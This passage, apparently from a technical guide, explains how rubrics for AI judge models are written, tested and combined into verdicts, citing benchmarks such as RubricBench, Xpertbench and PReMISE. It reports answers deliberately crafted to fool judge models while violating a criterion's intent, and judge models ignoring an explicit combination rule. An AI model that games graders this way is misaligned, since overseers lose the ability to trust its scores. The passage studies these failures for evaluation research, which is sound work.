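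Comments also leave out part of the standard. The system is given the passage that the reviewer commented on, so it isn't tested on whether a passage deserved a comment. Reviewers rarely comment on what is satisfactory, and their comments seldom show how much a fault counted towards the verdict. A rubric writer who works from old comments should show the list of criteria to a few reviewers and ask which ones could get a piece of work rejected.

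### Inferring criteria from old choices

Some archives contain only choices, such as which of two answers a reviewer preferred. A model can read each pair, propose a difference that explains the choice, and merge the proposals into a list of criteria. The developer then checks whether the list predicts choices that the model has not seen.

Critics object that criteria inferred from reviewers' choices will reflect accidental patterns in those choices. Suppose reviewers preferred the better-argued essay in each of 100 pairs, and that essay was also the longer one in 70. A model asked to explain the choices might propose the criterion "covers the topic comprehensively", which would predict most of them even though no reviewer had cared about coverage. Testing the criterion on more pairs from the same archive wouldn't expose the mistake, because the longer essay tends to win there too.

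The problem is worse if a judge model made the choices. Most of the judges in Soumik's experiment preferred markdown far more strongly than the human annotators did. Criteria inferred from those preferences would probably include "clear structure", which sounds like a standard but could in practice reward bullet points.

This objection is a reason to check inferred criteria, but not to ignore past choices, which can reveal things that reviewers would not think to mention. Past choices also don't always entrench a bias towards length. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, one criterion that emerged from comparisons required the response to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration".

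A rubric writer can test a suspect criterion on pairs in which the shorter or plainer work is better. She can also change only the suspect feature of one work in a pair and see whether reviewers change their minds. Zhang and colleagues avoided the difficulty altogether by hiding the answers from their experts, but this also kept the experts from learning from them. A compromise is to let experts read the answers without telling them which ones won.

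### Having a model write the criteria

A model can produce a rubric in seconds from the task alone. In one of their prompts, Zhang and colleagues instruct the model to break the request into checkable points and sort them into hard constraints, the main task, optional matters of style, and pitfalls.

People tend to like such lists, but that is weak evidence that the lists are complete. Eight of the nine practitioners who tried EvalGen were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggested criteria reflected what they wanted, and one said the suggestions cured writer's block. But one participant who found that the suggestions covered every criterion they wanted later gave the finished checks 1 out of 7 for agreement with their own grades. The low score may partly reflect how the program implemented the criteria.

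*RubricBench* is a more demanding test. It has 1,147 pairs of answers to requests in general chat, coding, science and mathematics, instruction following and safety. People had already chosen the better answer in each pair, and a judge that guessed would match them half the time. Zhang and colleagues had seven judge models choose the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric the judge wrote itself, and with the experts' rubric.

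| Judge model | No rubric | Own rubric | Experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Gemini-3-Flash gained 1.6 percentage points from using a rubric it wrote itself, which could easily be chance on this number of pairs. It gained another 27 points with the experts' rubric. The gap between the two rubrics was 22 to 28 points for every judge, weak or strong.

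A small study with people suggests that the rubrics themselves were at fault. On 100 of the pairs, two human annotators were right 92% of the time with the experts' rubrics, but only 61% of the time with rubrics that Gemini had written. Gemini's own accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 83% to 54%.

More compute didn't improve accuracy. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics per task instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, while Gemini-3-Flash stayed at about 57%. Asking the models to refine their rubrics changed accuracy by a point or less. By contrast, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with just two of the experts' criteria, picked at random, and 85.3% with up to eight.

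The comparison between people and machines also reflects how the experts' rubrics were made. Each was merged from two independent drafts and then checked further, and a single expert writing in a hurry might not have done as well. The judges also predate models such as Claude Opus 5.5, which may write better criteria.

### What the models left out

Zhang and colleagues also found that five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the experts' criteria. The method that recovered the most started from broad criteria that people had written. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing on the experts' lists. The researchers call this share the hallucination rate, though a criterion that the experts left out could still be a good one.

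A model judged whether each generated criterion matched an expert's, counting a match only if both would accept and reject essentially the same answers. "Gives a detailed explanation" therefore did not match "mentions concept X", so some of the criteria counted as missing were present in a vaguer form. In a sample of 200 generated criteria, human annotators agreed with the matching model 79% of the time, without correcting for chance agreement.

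The missing criteria matter most when the request is faulty. In one case, a user wants Java code that converts SQL queries into queries for MongoDB, another database system, and that handles "all the cases", which isn't realistic. The experts' rubric requires an answer to say so, define which queries it will support, and write code for those. The model's rubric treats the request as achievable and adds other requirements, including a particular software library that the user never mentioned. The first answer in the pair is a partial converter presented as handling everything, while the second states the limits and offers a narrower solution. The second answer wins under the experts' rubric but loses under the model's.

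In a similar case, a user asked what "120000 for 30 year" would come to in savings but gave no interest rate. The experts wanted the assistant to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so an answer with a made-up rate of 3% won.

The same weakness is greater on safety requests. The models' rubrics led to the right choice in only 25% to 39% of these pairs, compared with 89% to 95% for the experts' rubrics. One request was for a detailed, sexualised description of a real singer's headless body. The model's rubric checked whether the answer supplied the details, so it penalised the answer that properly refused. There were only about 80 safety pairs, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

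In all these cases, the model turned the wording of the request into a checklist, whereas the experts first considered whether the request made sense. Similarly, an academic reviewer asked to assess a paper's statistical test may reply that the data can't answer the paper's question. A rubric that a model wrote from the assignment would probably have no criterion for that.

### How the choice of pairs affects the gap

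Zhang and colleagues selected difficult pairs of answers from existing benchmarks. They kept a pair only if it met at least one of three conditions: the request had several requirements, some perhaps unstated; the worse answer looked better because it was at least one and a half times as long, had neater formatting or sounded more confident; or judging the pair required attention to faulty reasoning behind a plausible conclusion.

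This selection makes the gap larger than it would be on ordinary work. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-v3.2 and GPT-4o-mini were right only about 40% of the time, worse than guessing, which suggests that the superficial cues led them to the wrong answer. In most collections of answers, the longer and better-presented answer is more often the better one, so a judge that relies on such cues will be right more often. That also leaves less room for a rubric to help, since a judge that is already right on 80% of pairs can gain at most 20 points.

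Suppose one pair in five is as difficult as those in *RubricBench*, where experts' rubrics outperform a model's by 27 points, and the gap on the rest is 5 points. The average gap is then 0.2 × 27 + 0.8 × 5 = 9.4 points. The one-in-five share and the 5-point gap are invented, but they show why we shouldn't expect an expert's rubric to add 27 points everywhere. The ranking of the rubrics is more likely to carry over to other pairs than the size of the gap.

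The difficult pairs are still worth studying, because people can tell a good essay from a hopeless one without a careful rubric. Developers who train against a rubric are also likely to see more answers that look better than they are.

### Errors that remained with the experts' rubrics

Even with the experts' criteria, most judges got about 15% of the pairs wrong. Since people got 8% wrong in the smaller study, some pairs were probably ambiguous or had a doubtful label. But Zhang and colleagues also found that the judges made repeated mistakes in applying the criteria.

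Judges sometimes noticed that an answer failed an essential criterion and chose it anyway. One rubric required a complete replacement for some code. The judge wrote that the second answer didn't supply one, but still preferred it for its better explanation. Another rubric required the name of a real NFL quarterback, and both answers failed. The judge then counted the remaining criteria as if they were all equally important.

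When both answers to a question about hydration met every criterion, the judge broke the tie with a consideration of its own, partly because the rubric had no rule for ties. Judges also had trouble rejecting both answers when both were bad. In another version of the SQL case, the judge chose an answer that compiled but left out the conversion over one that did not compile. Better criteria wouldn't have prevented most of these errors, although marking some criteria as essential might have.

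### Attempts to improve generated rubrics

One remedy is to show the model rubrics that experts have written for similar tasks. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) tried this with HealthBench. For each new medical question, the program finds 20 similar questions and gives the model the physicians' rubrics for them before the model writes its own.

By their measure, the share of physicians' criteria that the model missed fell from 56% to 41%. The share of the model's criteria that matched none of the physicians' fell by about as much. They also scored answers with the generated rubrics and with the physicians' rubrics. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.43 with no examples, 0.47 with random examples and 0.55 with similar ones. So choosing relevant examples helps, but the generated rubrics still produce quite different rankings from the physicians'. The model was fairly small,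 with 14 billion parameters, and a larger one might do better with or without examples.

Dhole and Agichtein give the example of a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit. Without examples, the model wrote generally sensible criteria about urgency and getting her to a hospital. The physicians also listed particular complications, and they took off points for advising manoeuvres that a woman in labour can't perform on herself. Given similar rubrics as examples, the model wrote criteria that took more account of the setting, but some were repetitive. One gave points for advising a transfer and another took points off for failing to advise one, so an answer was penalised twice for the same omission. The physicians' list has some of the same repetition.

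This method needs a stock of expert rubrics for similar tasks, so it extends experts' work but cannot replace it. Other researchers generate criteria in stages, from coarse to fine, as Li and colleagues did for the dataset RubricHub. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) write in *CalibratedRubric* that automated methods of this kind still rely largely on rules of thumb to choose which criteria to keep.

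*CalibratedRubric* makes the selection more systematic. Several judge models apply every candidate criterion to the same answers, and the program estimates how consistently they can apply it:

estimate = (1 + answers on which all judges agree) / (2 + answers judged)

At the strictest setting, a criterion stays only if the estimate is at least 0.8. With 10 answers, the judges must therefore agree on at least 9, which gives an estimate of 10/12, or 0.83, since agreement on 8 gives only 0.75. On a set of legal tasks, this filter raised agreement with human graders from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743, although it used no human verdicts to select criteria.

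Part of that gain may come from removing criteria that are hard to judge. The filter would probably drop a criterion like "shows real understanding" because the judges would disagree about it, even if it is what the teacher cares about most. On the legal tasks, the judges' consistency on a criterion correlated only weakly (0.127) with their agreement with people. The judges were also more lenient, passing criteria 56% to 63% of the time, compared with 47% for people. The filter also can't add missing criteria, which were the main fault of the generated rubrics in *RubricBench*.

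Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, give a further reason not to treat agreement among judges as a substitute for asking reviewers. They had a model rewrite disputed criteria instead of discarding them. On a collection of news summaries, this raised agreement among five judge models by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that works for more than two graders, but agreement with human experts did not detectably change.

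The most promising use of a model is therefore to suggest criteria that an expert may have forgotten. It seems wise to have the expert write her own list first, since a plausible list from a model could stop her looking for criteria that it lacks. She can then take what she wants from the model's list, but should be wary of letting the model improve her wording. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), agreement between judge models and people fell by 15% to 20% when a model expanded criteria that people had written. Adding short, concrete examples to the criteria raised agreement.

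## Writing criteria that a model can check

A rubric writer has to word each criterion so that a judge model will apply it as the reviewers would. Careful wording removes much needless disagreement. It helps least when a reviewer's criterion is a judgement about the whole work, such as "the conclusion is not earned by the evidence", because a version that is easy to check will usually test for something else.

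### One property or several

A criterion should normally cover one property. If a criterion in the seasons rubric were "names the tilt and explains how it changes sunlight", an answer that only named the tilt would neither clearly pass nor clearly fail, and two judge models could reasonably disagree about it.

Like *PRBench*, *Xpertbench* requires each criterion to cover one thing and be plainly true or false, but some of its experts' criteria don't meet that standard. In a published rubric for a script in which Confucius and Socrates debate death, one criterion requires the right format, modern language, the right premise, accurate history and balanced dialogue. The experts may have combined these deliberately, since a script that fails any of them may be unacceptable. But another criterion asks for symbolic imagery that is "exquisite and natural", which is not plainly true or false. Presumably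 the experts cared about the imagery and found no better way to say so.

Splitting criteria can also go too far. In a genetics rubric from the same benchmark, at least five of the 30 criteria, worth 10 points each, depend on knowing that a chemical mark on the bacterial DNA stops a particular enzyme from cutting it. An answer that gets this fact right earns credit for it repeatedly, so the fact carries a very large weight, perhaps unintentionally. The rubric also contradicts itself, because one criterion puts the inserted DNA at 19,000 base pairs or more in every sample and another gives 15,500 as an example. Someone checking the criteria one at a time would miss both problems.

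### Yes or no, or several levels

*ResearchRubrics*, a benchmark of 101 research tasks with 2,593 human-written criteria, has useful figures on whether to allow partial credit. Nine expert annotators graded 303 reports by three commercial research systems, and three judge models graded the same reports. The possible verdicts were "satisfied", "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied". The researchers counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied" to get yes/no verdicts.

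Agreement between the people and the judge models (macro F1) was 0.72 to 0.76 with yes/no verdicts but only 0.53 to 0.57 with three-level verdicts. The researchers conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good reports from bad ones.

Most of the gain, however, comes from using fewer verdicts, which raises the score a grader would get by guessing. If a grader guesses at random but uses each verdict as often as it is correct, the precision, recall and F1 for each verdict all equal its frequency. The frequencies add up to 1, so macro F1, their average, is 1/2 with two verdicts and 1/3 with three. Averaged over the judge models and research systems, agreement was 0.730 with two verdicts and 0.545 with three, which is 0.230 and 0.212 above guessing, respectively.

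The yes/no verdicts still look better as a share of the possible improvement on guessing, at 46% against 32% for the three-level verdicts, but merging two levels would be expected to raise that share. If a person chose "partially satisfied" and the judge model chose "not satisfied", the merger turns their disagreement into agreement, though neither has judged any better. With three levels, macro F1 also counts this near miss as heavily as a confusion between "satisfied" and "not satisfied". A weighted kappa would be a fairer measure for the three levels.

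Both schemes ranked the three research systems in the same order, but three systems are too few to show that partial credit doesn't help tell good reports from bad. A better test would have people answer yes or no from the start, then check which scheme's totals are closer to their overall judgements.

Yes/no grading can lose distinctions that matter. A pupil who writes that Earth's tilt gives us "more light" may get the same 0 as one who writes nothing about light. The rubric writer can prevent this with two yes/no criteria, one for saying that the tilt changes how much sunlight we get and one for explaining why. The total score can then be 0, 1 or 2.

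### General or written for one task

A judge model often needs subject knowledge to apply a general criterion. To apply "gives correct figures", it needs the correct figures. A finance criterion in *Xpertbench* supplies the figure by requiring the answer to put Lockheed Martin's 2023 ratio of new orders to sales within 2% of 1.16. A judge model can check that without any knowledge of defence contractors. The experts' rubrics that helped judge models so much in *RubricBench* were also written separately for each task.

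Specific criteria take a lot of labour to produce. *ResearchRubrics* took more than 2,800 hours of work, or about 28 hours per task. This may be worthwhile when dozens of AI systems will attempt the same task, but a journal reviews each paper once, and no editor will spend 28 hours on a rubric for it. A specific criterion can also reject a good answer that its writer didn't think of.

One compromise is a general criterion with a few specific examples in brackets. In *ResearchRubrics*, examples of this kind raised agreement by 1 to 4 points of macro F1. Criteria that a model had expanded scored only 0.51 to 0.56 on yes/no verdicts, little better than guessing. The human reviewers presumably judged against the original wording, so the judge models may have been answering slightly different questions.

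### Merits and faults

A rubric writer can reward an answer for avoiding a fault or penalise it for having the fault. Only the first method gives points to an answer that says nothing. The law rubric published with *Xpertbench* has 13 criteria worth 7 points each, and three of them prohibit something, such as confusing a pledge with a transfer. Read literally, the rubric gives a blank page 21 points out of 91, or 23%, because a blank page does none of the prohibited things.

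*ResearchRubrics* gives a fault a negative weight that applies only if the fault is present, so a blank page earns no points for avoiding faults. The criterion therefore has to describe the fault. "Avoids jargon" with a weight of −3 would penalize writing that avoids jargon, so the criterion should be "uses unexplained jargon".

A rubric can also count one mistake twice if it rewards a merit and penalises the matching fault. The generated rubric about the woman in labour does this, as does the law rubric in its criteria on the order in which a financing company may claim from two parties.

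### What counts as evidence

A judge model has access only to the work and whatever else the developer supplies. If the criterion is "the researchers assigned schools at random", the model can check only whether the paper states this. The criterion would be better worded as "the paper states that the researchers assigned schools at random", with the truth of the statement left to someone who can investigate it.

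Criteria that only require a mention are easy to satisfy with a stock phrase. For example, "more research is needed" would pass "Mentions a limitation". "Names a limitation and says which conclusion it weakens" is harder to meet without thinking about the study. It also helps to have the judge model quote the passage it relied on, so that a person can check the verdict in a few seconds.

Even so, people and models can disagree about how much evidence is enough. *ResearchRubrics* found that they disagreed slightly more often about references and about combining information from several sources, after adjusting for how common each kind of criterion was. It suggests that judge models have trouble deciding when a reference or argument is adequate.

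### "The conclusion is not earned by the evidence"

Suppose a reviewer of research papers often makes this remark, and a rubric writer wants a judge model to catch the papers that deserve it. She asks him what he looks for and writes five criteria:

1. The results section reports a finding that bears on the main claim.
2. If the main claim is about a cause, the researchers assigned subjects at random.
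3. The conclusion covers only the kinds of people or places that the researchers studied.
4. The paper names another explanation for the finding and gives evidence against it.
5. The paper gives a margin of error for the main finding.

All five are sensible, and a judge model could check each of them from the text. Here are two invented papers.

In the first, researchers randomly assign 40 schools either to use a reading app or to carry on as usual. After a year, pupils with the app score 6 points higher on a comprehension test, with a margin of error of 2 points. The paper shows that these pupils did not spend more time on reading lessons, and concludes that the app improved comprehension in the schools studied. But the company that makes the app also wrote the test, and the questions have the same unusual format as the app's exercises, so the pupils may have scored higher only because they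 were used to the format.

The other paper is about nine patients on a hospital ward who caught the same rare bacterium. All nine had received a drip from one batch, and none of the 200 patients on other batches fell ill. The doctors found the bacterium in unopened bags from the batch, and the infections stopped when the hospital withdrew it. The paper considers whether a member of staff spread the infection, and shows that nobody had treated all nine patients. It concludes that the batch caused the infections on the ward. The doctors did not assign patients to batches at random, and they give no margin of error.

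| Criterion | App paper | Drip paper | What the wording dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Relevant finding | Pass | Pass | How strongly the finding supports the claim |
| 2. Random assignment | Pass | Fail | Other ways of establishing a cause |
| 3. Claim within the sample | Pass | Pass | Whether a wider claim would be reasonable |
| 4. Rival explanation | Pass | Pass | Whether it is the rival a sceptic would raise |
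| 5. Margin of error | Pass | Fail | Doubts that have nothing to do with chance |

With equal weights, the app paper scores 1 and the drip paper scores 0.6. Yet the reviewer would criticize only the app paper for drawing a conclusion it hasn't justified.

To try to repair the list, the rubric writer could change the second criterion to "random assignment or another design that rules out other causes", which would let the drip paper pass. But deciding whether a design rules out other causes takes much the same judgement as the reviewer's original remark did. For the app paper, she could add a criterion about tests that resemble the training. That would catch this fault, but not the fault in the next paper, where half the weakest pupils left before the test.

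The remark is also about how well the evidence supports the claim. If the app paper had concluded only that pupils did better on this particular test, the same evidence would have been enough. The third criterion covers one aspect of this, but none of the five covers whether the evidence as a whole is strong enough for the claim.

The five criteria are still useful. A student who surveys 50 classmates and concludes that phones make teenagers lonely will fail at least the second, so she will know what to fix. The rubric writer could also add the reviewer's remark as a sixth criterion, though judge models will agree less about it.

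### Precise rules and open standards

Lawmakers face a similar choice. They can tell people to drive no faster than 55 miles an hour, which legal scholars call a rule, or to drive at a reasonable speed, which the scholars call a standard. "Open standard" is a clearer term for the legal sense here, because a reviewer's standard is the level of quality the reviewer requires.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the costs of rules and open standards. Rules usually take more work to write, because somebody has to decide in advance what they require. Open standards take more work to apply, because each person, and later each court, has to work out what is reasonable.

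A precise rubric takes longer to write than an open one but can be faster to use, so it saves time overall only if there are enough essays to mark. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a precise rubric takes ten hours to write and an open one takes one hour, and that an examiner needs 5 minutes per essay with the precise rubric and 20 with the open one. The precise rubric saves 15 minutes per essay, so it makes up for the extra nine hours after 36 essays. This is why exam boards write detailed mark schemes and a supervisor with three students doesn't.

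A judge model can apply an open criterion such as "well argued" about as quickly as a precise one such as "cites three sources". But its verdicts on open criteria are less consistent, and people have to spend more time checking them. Consistency is therefore a developer's main reason to prefer precise criteria.

A rule also gives wrong results in cases its author did not foresee. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is too high in thick fog and needlessly low for an ambulance. Similarly, the five criteria let through the app paper and penalised the drip paper. Adding detail can help, such as an exception for ambulances. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. Lawmakers can settle the details beforehand or leave them for a court to decide after somebody has acted. So a rubric writer who foresees outbreak investigations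 can write an exception for them and still have a precise rule, but somebody has to decide unforeseen cases after reading the paper.

An open criterion, such as "adequate evidence", leaves the judge model to decide what it means. Courts interpreting a vague standard can look up earlier decisions, but a judge model usually grades each work without seeing its other verdicts, so it may interpret the same criterion differently from one paper to the next.

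Kaplow adds that people are more likely to do what a law intends if they can easily find out what it requires. This helps in a classroom, where a pupil told to limit her claim to the people she studied can do so, but it helps less when the writer mainly wants a high score.

### Showing the judge model a graded case

Developers can show a judge model how to apply a criterion by giving it work that an expert has graded. For the seasons criterion about sunlight, a teacher could show the model the sentence "the tilt gives us more light", graded 0, with the comment that it doesn't say why. This conveys the required level of explanation better than adding the word "clearly" to the criterion would. Without the comment, the model might infer that the answer failed because it was short.

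*Xpertbench*, from ByteDance, uses this method and calls it ShotJudge. For each task, GPT-5 first writes an answer. Experts grade that answer 0 or 1 on every criterion and explain each verdict, and senior experts check the grading. The judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then receives the task, the rubric and the graded answer, and grades another model's answer to the same task.

To compare the judge model with human experts, the researchers subtracted the disagreement rate from the agreement rate and got 52.0%. If every comparison counted as one or the other, the model agreed with the experts 76% of the time and disagreed 24%. The researchers report that this is significantly better than judging without a graded example, but they give no figure for that condition, so readers can't tell how much the example contributed.

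Because the graded example responds to the same task, the experts' comments may give the judge model facts it needs without teaching it much about their standard. Lin's finding that the official answer mattered more than the criteria makes this plausible. Testing the judge model with a graded example from a different task would help separate the two effects.

A single example also shows little about borderline cases. If GPT-5's answer fails a criterion badly, it doesn't show the judge model how to treat a near miss. Two answers, one just good enough and one not quite, would be more informative, but they would take more of the experts' time. That time is already limited, since the researchers used ShotJudge on only 245 of the 1,346 tasks. An example can't easily make up for a missing criterion either. The expert may point out a fault in a comment, but if no criterion covers it, the judge model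 still returns verdicts only on the listed criteria.

### Auditing a finished rubric

Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, treat a rubric as part of a measuring instrument. A judge model with one rubric is a different instrument from the same model with another rubric, so they test the two together. They are concerned with reusable rubrics, which apply to many requests, and they audit them in four ways:

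- **Structure.** Three judge models check whether each criterion measures one behaviour, has consistent scoring conditions, can be decided from the material supplied, describes high and low scores concretely, and makes clear when it applies. A criterion gets one point for each.
- **Reliability.** The researchers measure whether different judge models agree, whether one model repeats its own verdicts, and whether its scores survive a paraphrase of the rubric.
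- **Fit to preferences.** They check how often a judge model with the rubric picks the answer that people preferred.
- **Resistance to gaming.** One model writes answers meant to score well on a criterion while violating its intent. A second model scores them, and a third decides, without seeing the scores, whether each high-scoring answer really is a cheat. The "fool rate" is the share of attempts that score at least 7 out of 10 and turn out to be cheats.

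Roy and colleagues audited rubrics from their own method and five earlier methods: AgentEval, which starts from task descriptions, and Auto-Rubric, AutoRule, CritiQ and Inverse CAI, which start from people's choices between answers. The results below are averages over four datasets of such choices.

| Method | Structure (out of 5) | Agreement among judges (alpha) | Fool rate | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
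| AgentEval | 3.38 | 0.58 | 33% | 68.2% |
| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | 0.32 | 30% | 68.7% |
| AutoRule | 2.12 | 0.51 | 50% | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 4.40 | 0.36 | 44% | 68.1% |
| Inverse CAI | 3.44 | 0.56 | 52% | 67.5% |
| PReMISE, before repairs | 4.21 | 0.53 | 46% | 65.0% |

No method is best at everything. Judge models agreed quite well when they used the Inverse CAI rubrics, but more than half of the attempts to fool them succeeded. When they used Auto-Rubric, they agreed least but were hardest to fool.

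Careful wording isn't enough to make a criterion useful, because a clear criterion can still be about something that people don't care about. AutoRule's criteria have by far the worst structure scores, but judge models that used them matched people's choices 68.2% of the time, about 3 percentage points more than with the much better-formed PReMISE criteria. Models assigned the structure scores, so people might have rated the wording differently.

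Roy and colleagues found that some criteria in their rubrics distinguished between answers without predicting which one people preferred. Length, for example, may distinguish many pairs even though the longer answer wins only about half the time. When they dropped criteria that did not favour the answers people had chosen, accuracy rose from 65.0% to 68.6%, but the structure score fell from 4.21 to 3.83.

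Their other repair was to have a model rewrite criteria that could be gamed. The model could add a clause about what not to reward, a cap on the score when something essential is missing, or a condition for when the criterion applies. To keep the criteria usable, they limited each one to 150 words and at most two clauses against gaming. The fool rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement among judges hardly changed, from 0.531 to 0.519, and accuracy didn't improve. Further rewriting lowered the fool rate to 29.9%, but agreement fell to 0.488.

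These rates depend on the models involved. When three people checked the answers that the third model had called cheats, a majority confirmed 72.7% of them, so the fool rates may be somewhat too high. A more capable attacker could raise the rates. Roy and colleagues think the specific wording of their original criteria made them easier to exploit, because it gave the attacker a precise target. Kaplow's observation about rules also applies to attackers, who can more easily comply with a criterion that spells out what it requires.

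## Combining criteria into a verdict

Criterion scores often don't settle which of two works is better, because each work may do better on some criteria. Somebody then has to decide how much weight to give each criterion, and many rubrics don't specify this.

Pan and colleagues illustrate the problem with the question "How can I get to campus?" Answer A suggests walking, which is free, or taking the bus, which is faster for longer trips. Answer B briefly recommends one option. The rubric has four yes/no criteria and no fixed weights, so it allows both weightings below.

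| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under the first weighting, loses by the same margin under the second, and ties with B when the weights are equal. A student planning her term might prefer A, and one who is late for a lecture might prefer B, but the rubric gives no reason to side with either.

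### When a rubric supports a verdict

Pan and colleagues propose that a rubric supports a verdict only if every weighting it permits gives the same winner. To compare A and B, a program subtracts B's score from A's on each criterion, then finds the lowest and highest values that the weighted sum of these differences can take. A wins if both values are above zero, and B wins if both are below zero. Otherwise the program withholds a verdict.

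In the travel example, let t be the weight on each of the two criteria that A passes. A scores 2t and B scores 1 − 2t, so A's lead is 4t − 1. The lead ranges from −0.40 when t is 0.15 to +0.40 when t is 0.35, so the program returns no winner. If the rubric writer adds that t must be at least 0.30, A leads by at least 0.20 and wins. Narrowing the permitted weightings can settle more comparisons, but it can't reverse a verdict the rubric already supported.

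Some rubrics indicate nothing about the weights except that every criterion counts for something. One work then beats another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Economists call this Pareto dominance.

### How judge models fill the gap

Judge models rarely withhold a verdict unless told to. Pan and colleagues generated simple tasks, such as deciding whether 66 or 11 is larger, and answers that passed or failed five criteria: correctness, supporting facts, format, length and the use of a required word. When they asked six open-weight models which answer was better overall, with a tie allowed, the models picked a winner in 97% to 100% of 849 conflicts between criteria.

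The test described earlier was much easier. It gave the models the criterion scores and told them to withhold a verdict in any conflict, without using weights, priorities or majority votes. All six models were right every time when one answer dominated or the two were equal. But they still picked unsupported winners in the 1,345 conflicts, at rates ranging from 9% for Mistral-Small-24B to 81% for GLM-4-9B.

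Many of these choices depended on the order of the answers. GLM-4-9B picked the first answer in both orders in 766 of the conflicts. Across all six models, only 577 choices stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order, and all of them went to the answer that had won more criteria. In effect, these models were taking a majority vote, which the prompt had prohibited and which gives the same winner as equal weights.

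Step-by-step reasoning largely fixed this problem. With it switched on, three models broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgements of conflicts and still named the right winner when there was no conflict. With reasoning off and the other settings unchanged, the same models made 376 majority choices that stayed the same after the swap.

Even a model that can follow a rule for combining criteria needs to be given one. GPT-6.1-sol, a frontier model, read the actual answers in 200 conflicts, each in both orders. With the explicit rule, it never named a winner. When the prompt left the trade-offs unspecified, it named one in 176 of the 400 judgements. In 119 of those 176 (29.8% of all 400), it did not state the assumption its choice depended on. Naming a winner isn't necessarily a mistake if the user wants one, but the user should know that the model supplied part of the standard. The researchers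 changed the output format along with the instruction, so the exact percentage may depend partly on the format.

A developer can avoid the problem by having the model return only a score for each criterion. An ordinary program can then apply the declared rule and report any conflict the rule does not settle.

### Whose criterion scores

Applying the rule correctly doesn't guarantee a verdict the reviewer would accept, as Pan and colleagues' test with human ratings, described earlier, shows. The test used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compared each pair of answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also gave an overall preference. The program's fixed rule was Pareto dominance.

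The program contradicted a person's overall preference 0.6% of the time when it used her own criterion scores, and 28.8% of the time when it used the average of the other three people's scores. Using a single other person's scores caused a similar increase, so averaging was not the cause.

The 0.6% probably makes the rule look better than it is. Sadler found that markers adjust criterion scores to fit an overall view they have already formed. If MultiPref's raters did the same, the rule was partly recovering a verdict they had built into the scores. A judge model's scores never come from the person whose verdict is being predicted, so the 28.8% figure is more relevant to developers, although a judge model could do better or worse than another human rater.

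GPT-6.1-sol had this difficulty too. On 23 pairs, all four people agreed about which answer was better on each criterion, and different criteria favoured different answers. Given the explicit rule, the model should have withheld a verdict every time, but it named a winner in 16 of 45 usable judgements. In all 16, the winner followed from the model's own criterion scores, which differed from the people's.

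### Declaring a trade-off, or leaving the case to a person

A developer who needs more verdicts than Pareto dominance allows can declare a trade-off between criteria. Pan and colleagues measured the drawbacks on HUMAINE, a set of 30,425 comparisons between AI systems in which people judged an overall winner and four criteria: task performance, communication style, how the interaction went, and trust and safety. Their trade-off required each criterion's weight to be between 0.20 and 0.40.

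This rule settles conflicts in which one system wins three criteria and loses the fourth. Even if the lost criterion has the maximum weight of 0.40, the other three total 0.60. If one system wins two criteria, loses one and ties on one, the rule gives no verdict, because the two it wins may have weights of only 0.20 each, and the one it loses may have 0.40. Equal weights would settle both cases.

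| How the comparison is settled | Share of all comparisons | Contradicted the person's overall choice |
|---|---|---|
| One system dominates | 78.0% | 0.9% |
| Added by the declared trade-off | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| Added by equal weights | 7.3% | 13.1% |
| Still tied under equal weights | 12.2% | no verdict |

The last column leaves out comparisons in which the person had no overall preference. The 13.1% follows from the researchers' counts of verdicts and errors.

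Verdicts on the harder cases are less accurate, but even the added equal-weight verdicts are right about 87% of the time. That may be good enough for ranking chatbots over thousands of conversations. It is less acceptable for rejecting a student's thesis, where a person should decide the doubtful cases. A reviewer who checked only the comparisons that equal weights settled and the declared trade-off did not would see 54% of the errors by checking about 8% of the equal-weight verdicts.

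A trade-off can also protect a criterion that matters more. Another version allowed safety a weight of up to 0.55, so a system that won on the other three criteria but lost on safety no longer won automatically. The change withheld 238 verdicts and avoided 14 errors. All these error rates come from people's criterion scores and would probably be higher with scores from a judge model.

### Declared weights and the weights markers use

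The simplest way to get weights is to have experts state them, as the annotators did for *LifeSearch*. But the weights experts state may differ from the ones they use.

*Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics* (2019) compared the two in a science department at a British university. Three lecturers, who could also draw on interviews with five colleagues, wrote down how much each criterion should count in exam essays. For a year, markers then gave overall marks as usual and also rated each essay on the criteria, producing 3,436 marked answers from second- and third-year students.

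The researchers predicted the overall marks from the criterion ratings with a random forest. This method averages many decision trees, each of which repeatedly splits the essays with questions such as "Is the rating for literature above 60?" The researchers turned each criterion's contribution to the predictions into a percentage. For third-year essays the results were:

| Criterion | Lecturers expected | Fitted to marks |
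|---|---|---|
| Critical reflection | 30% | 15% |
| Development of the argument | 30% | 16% |
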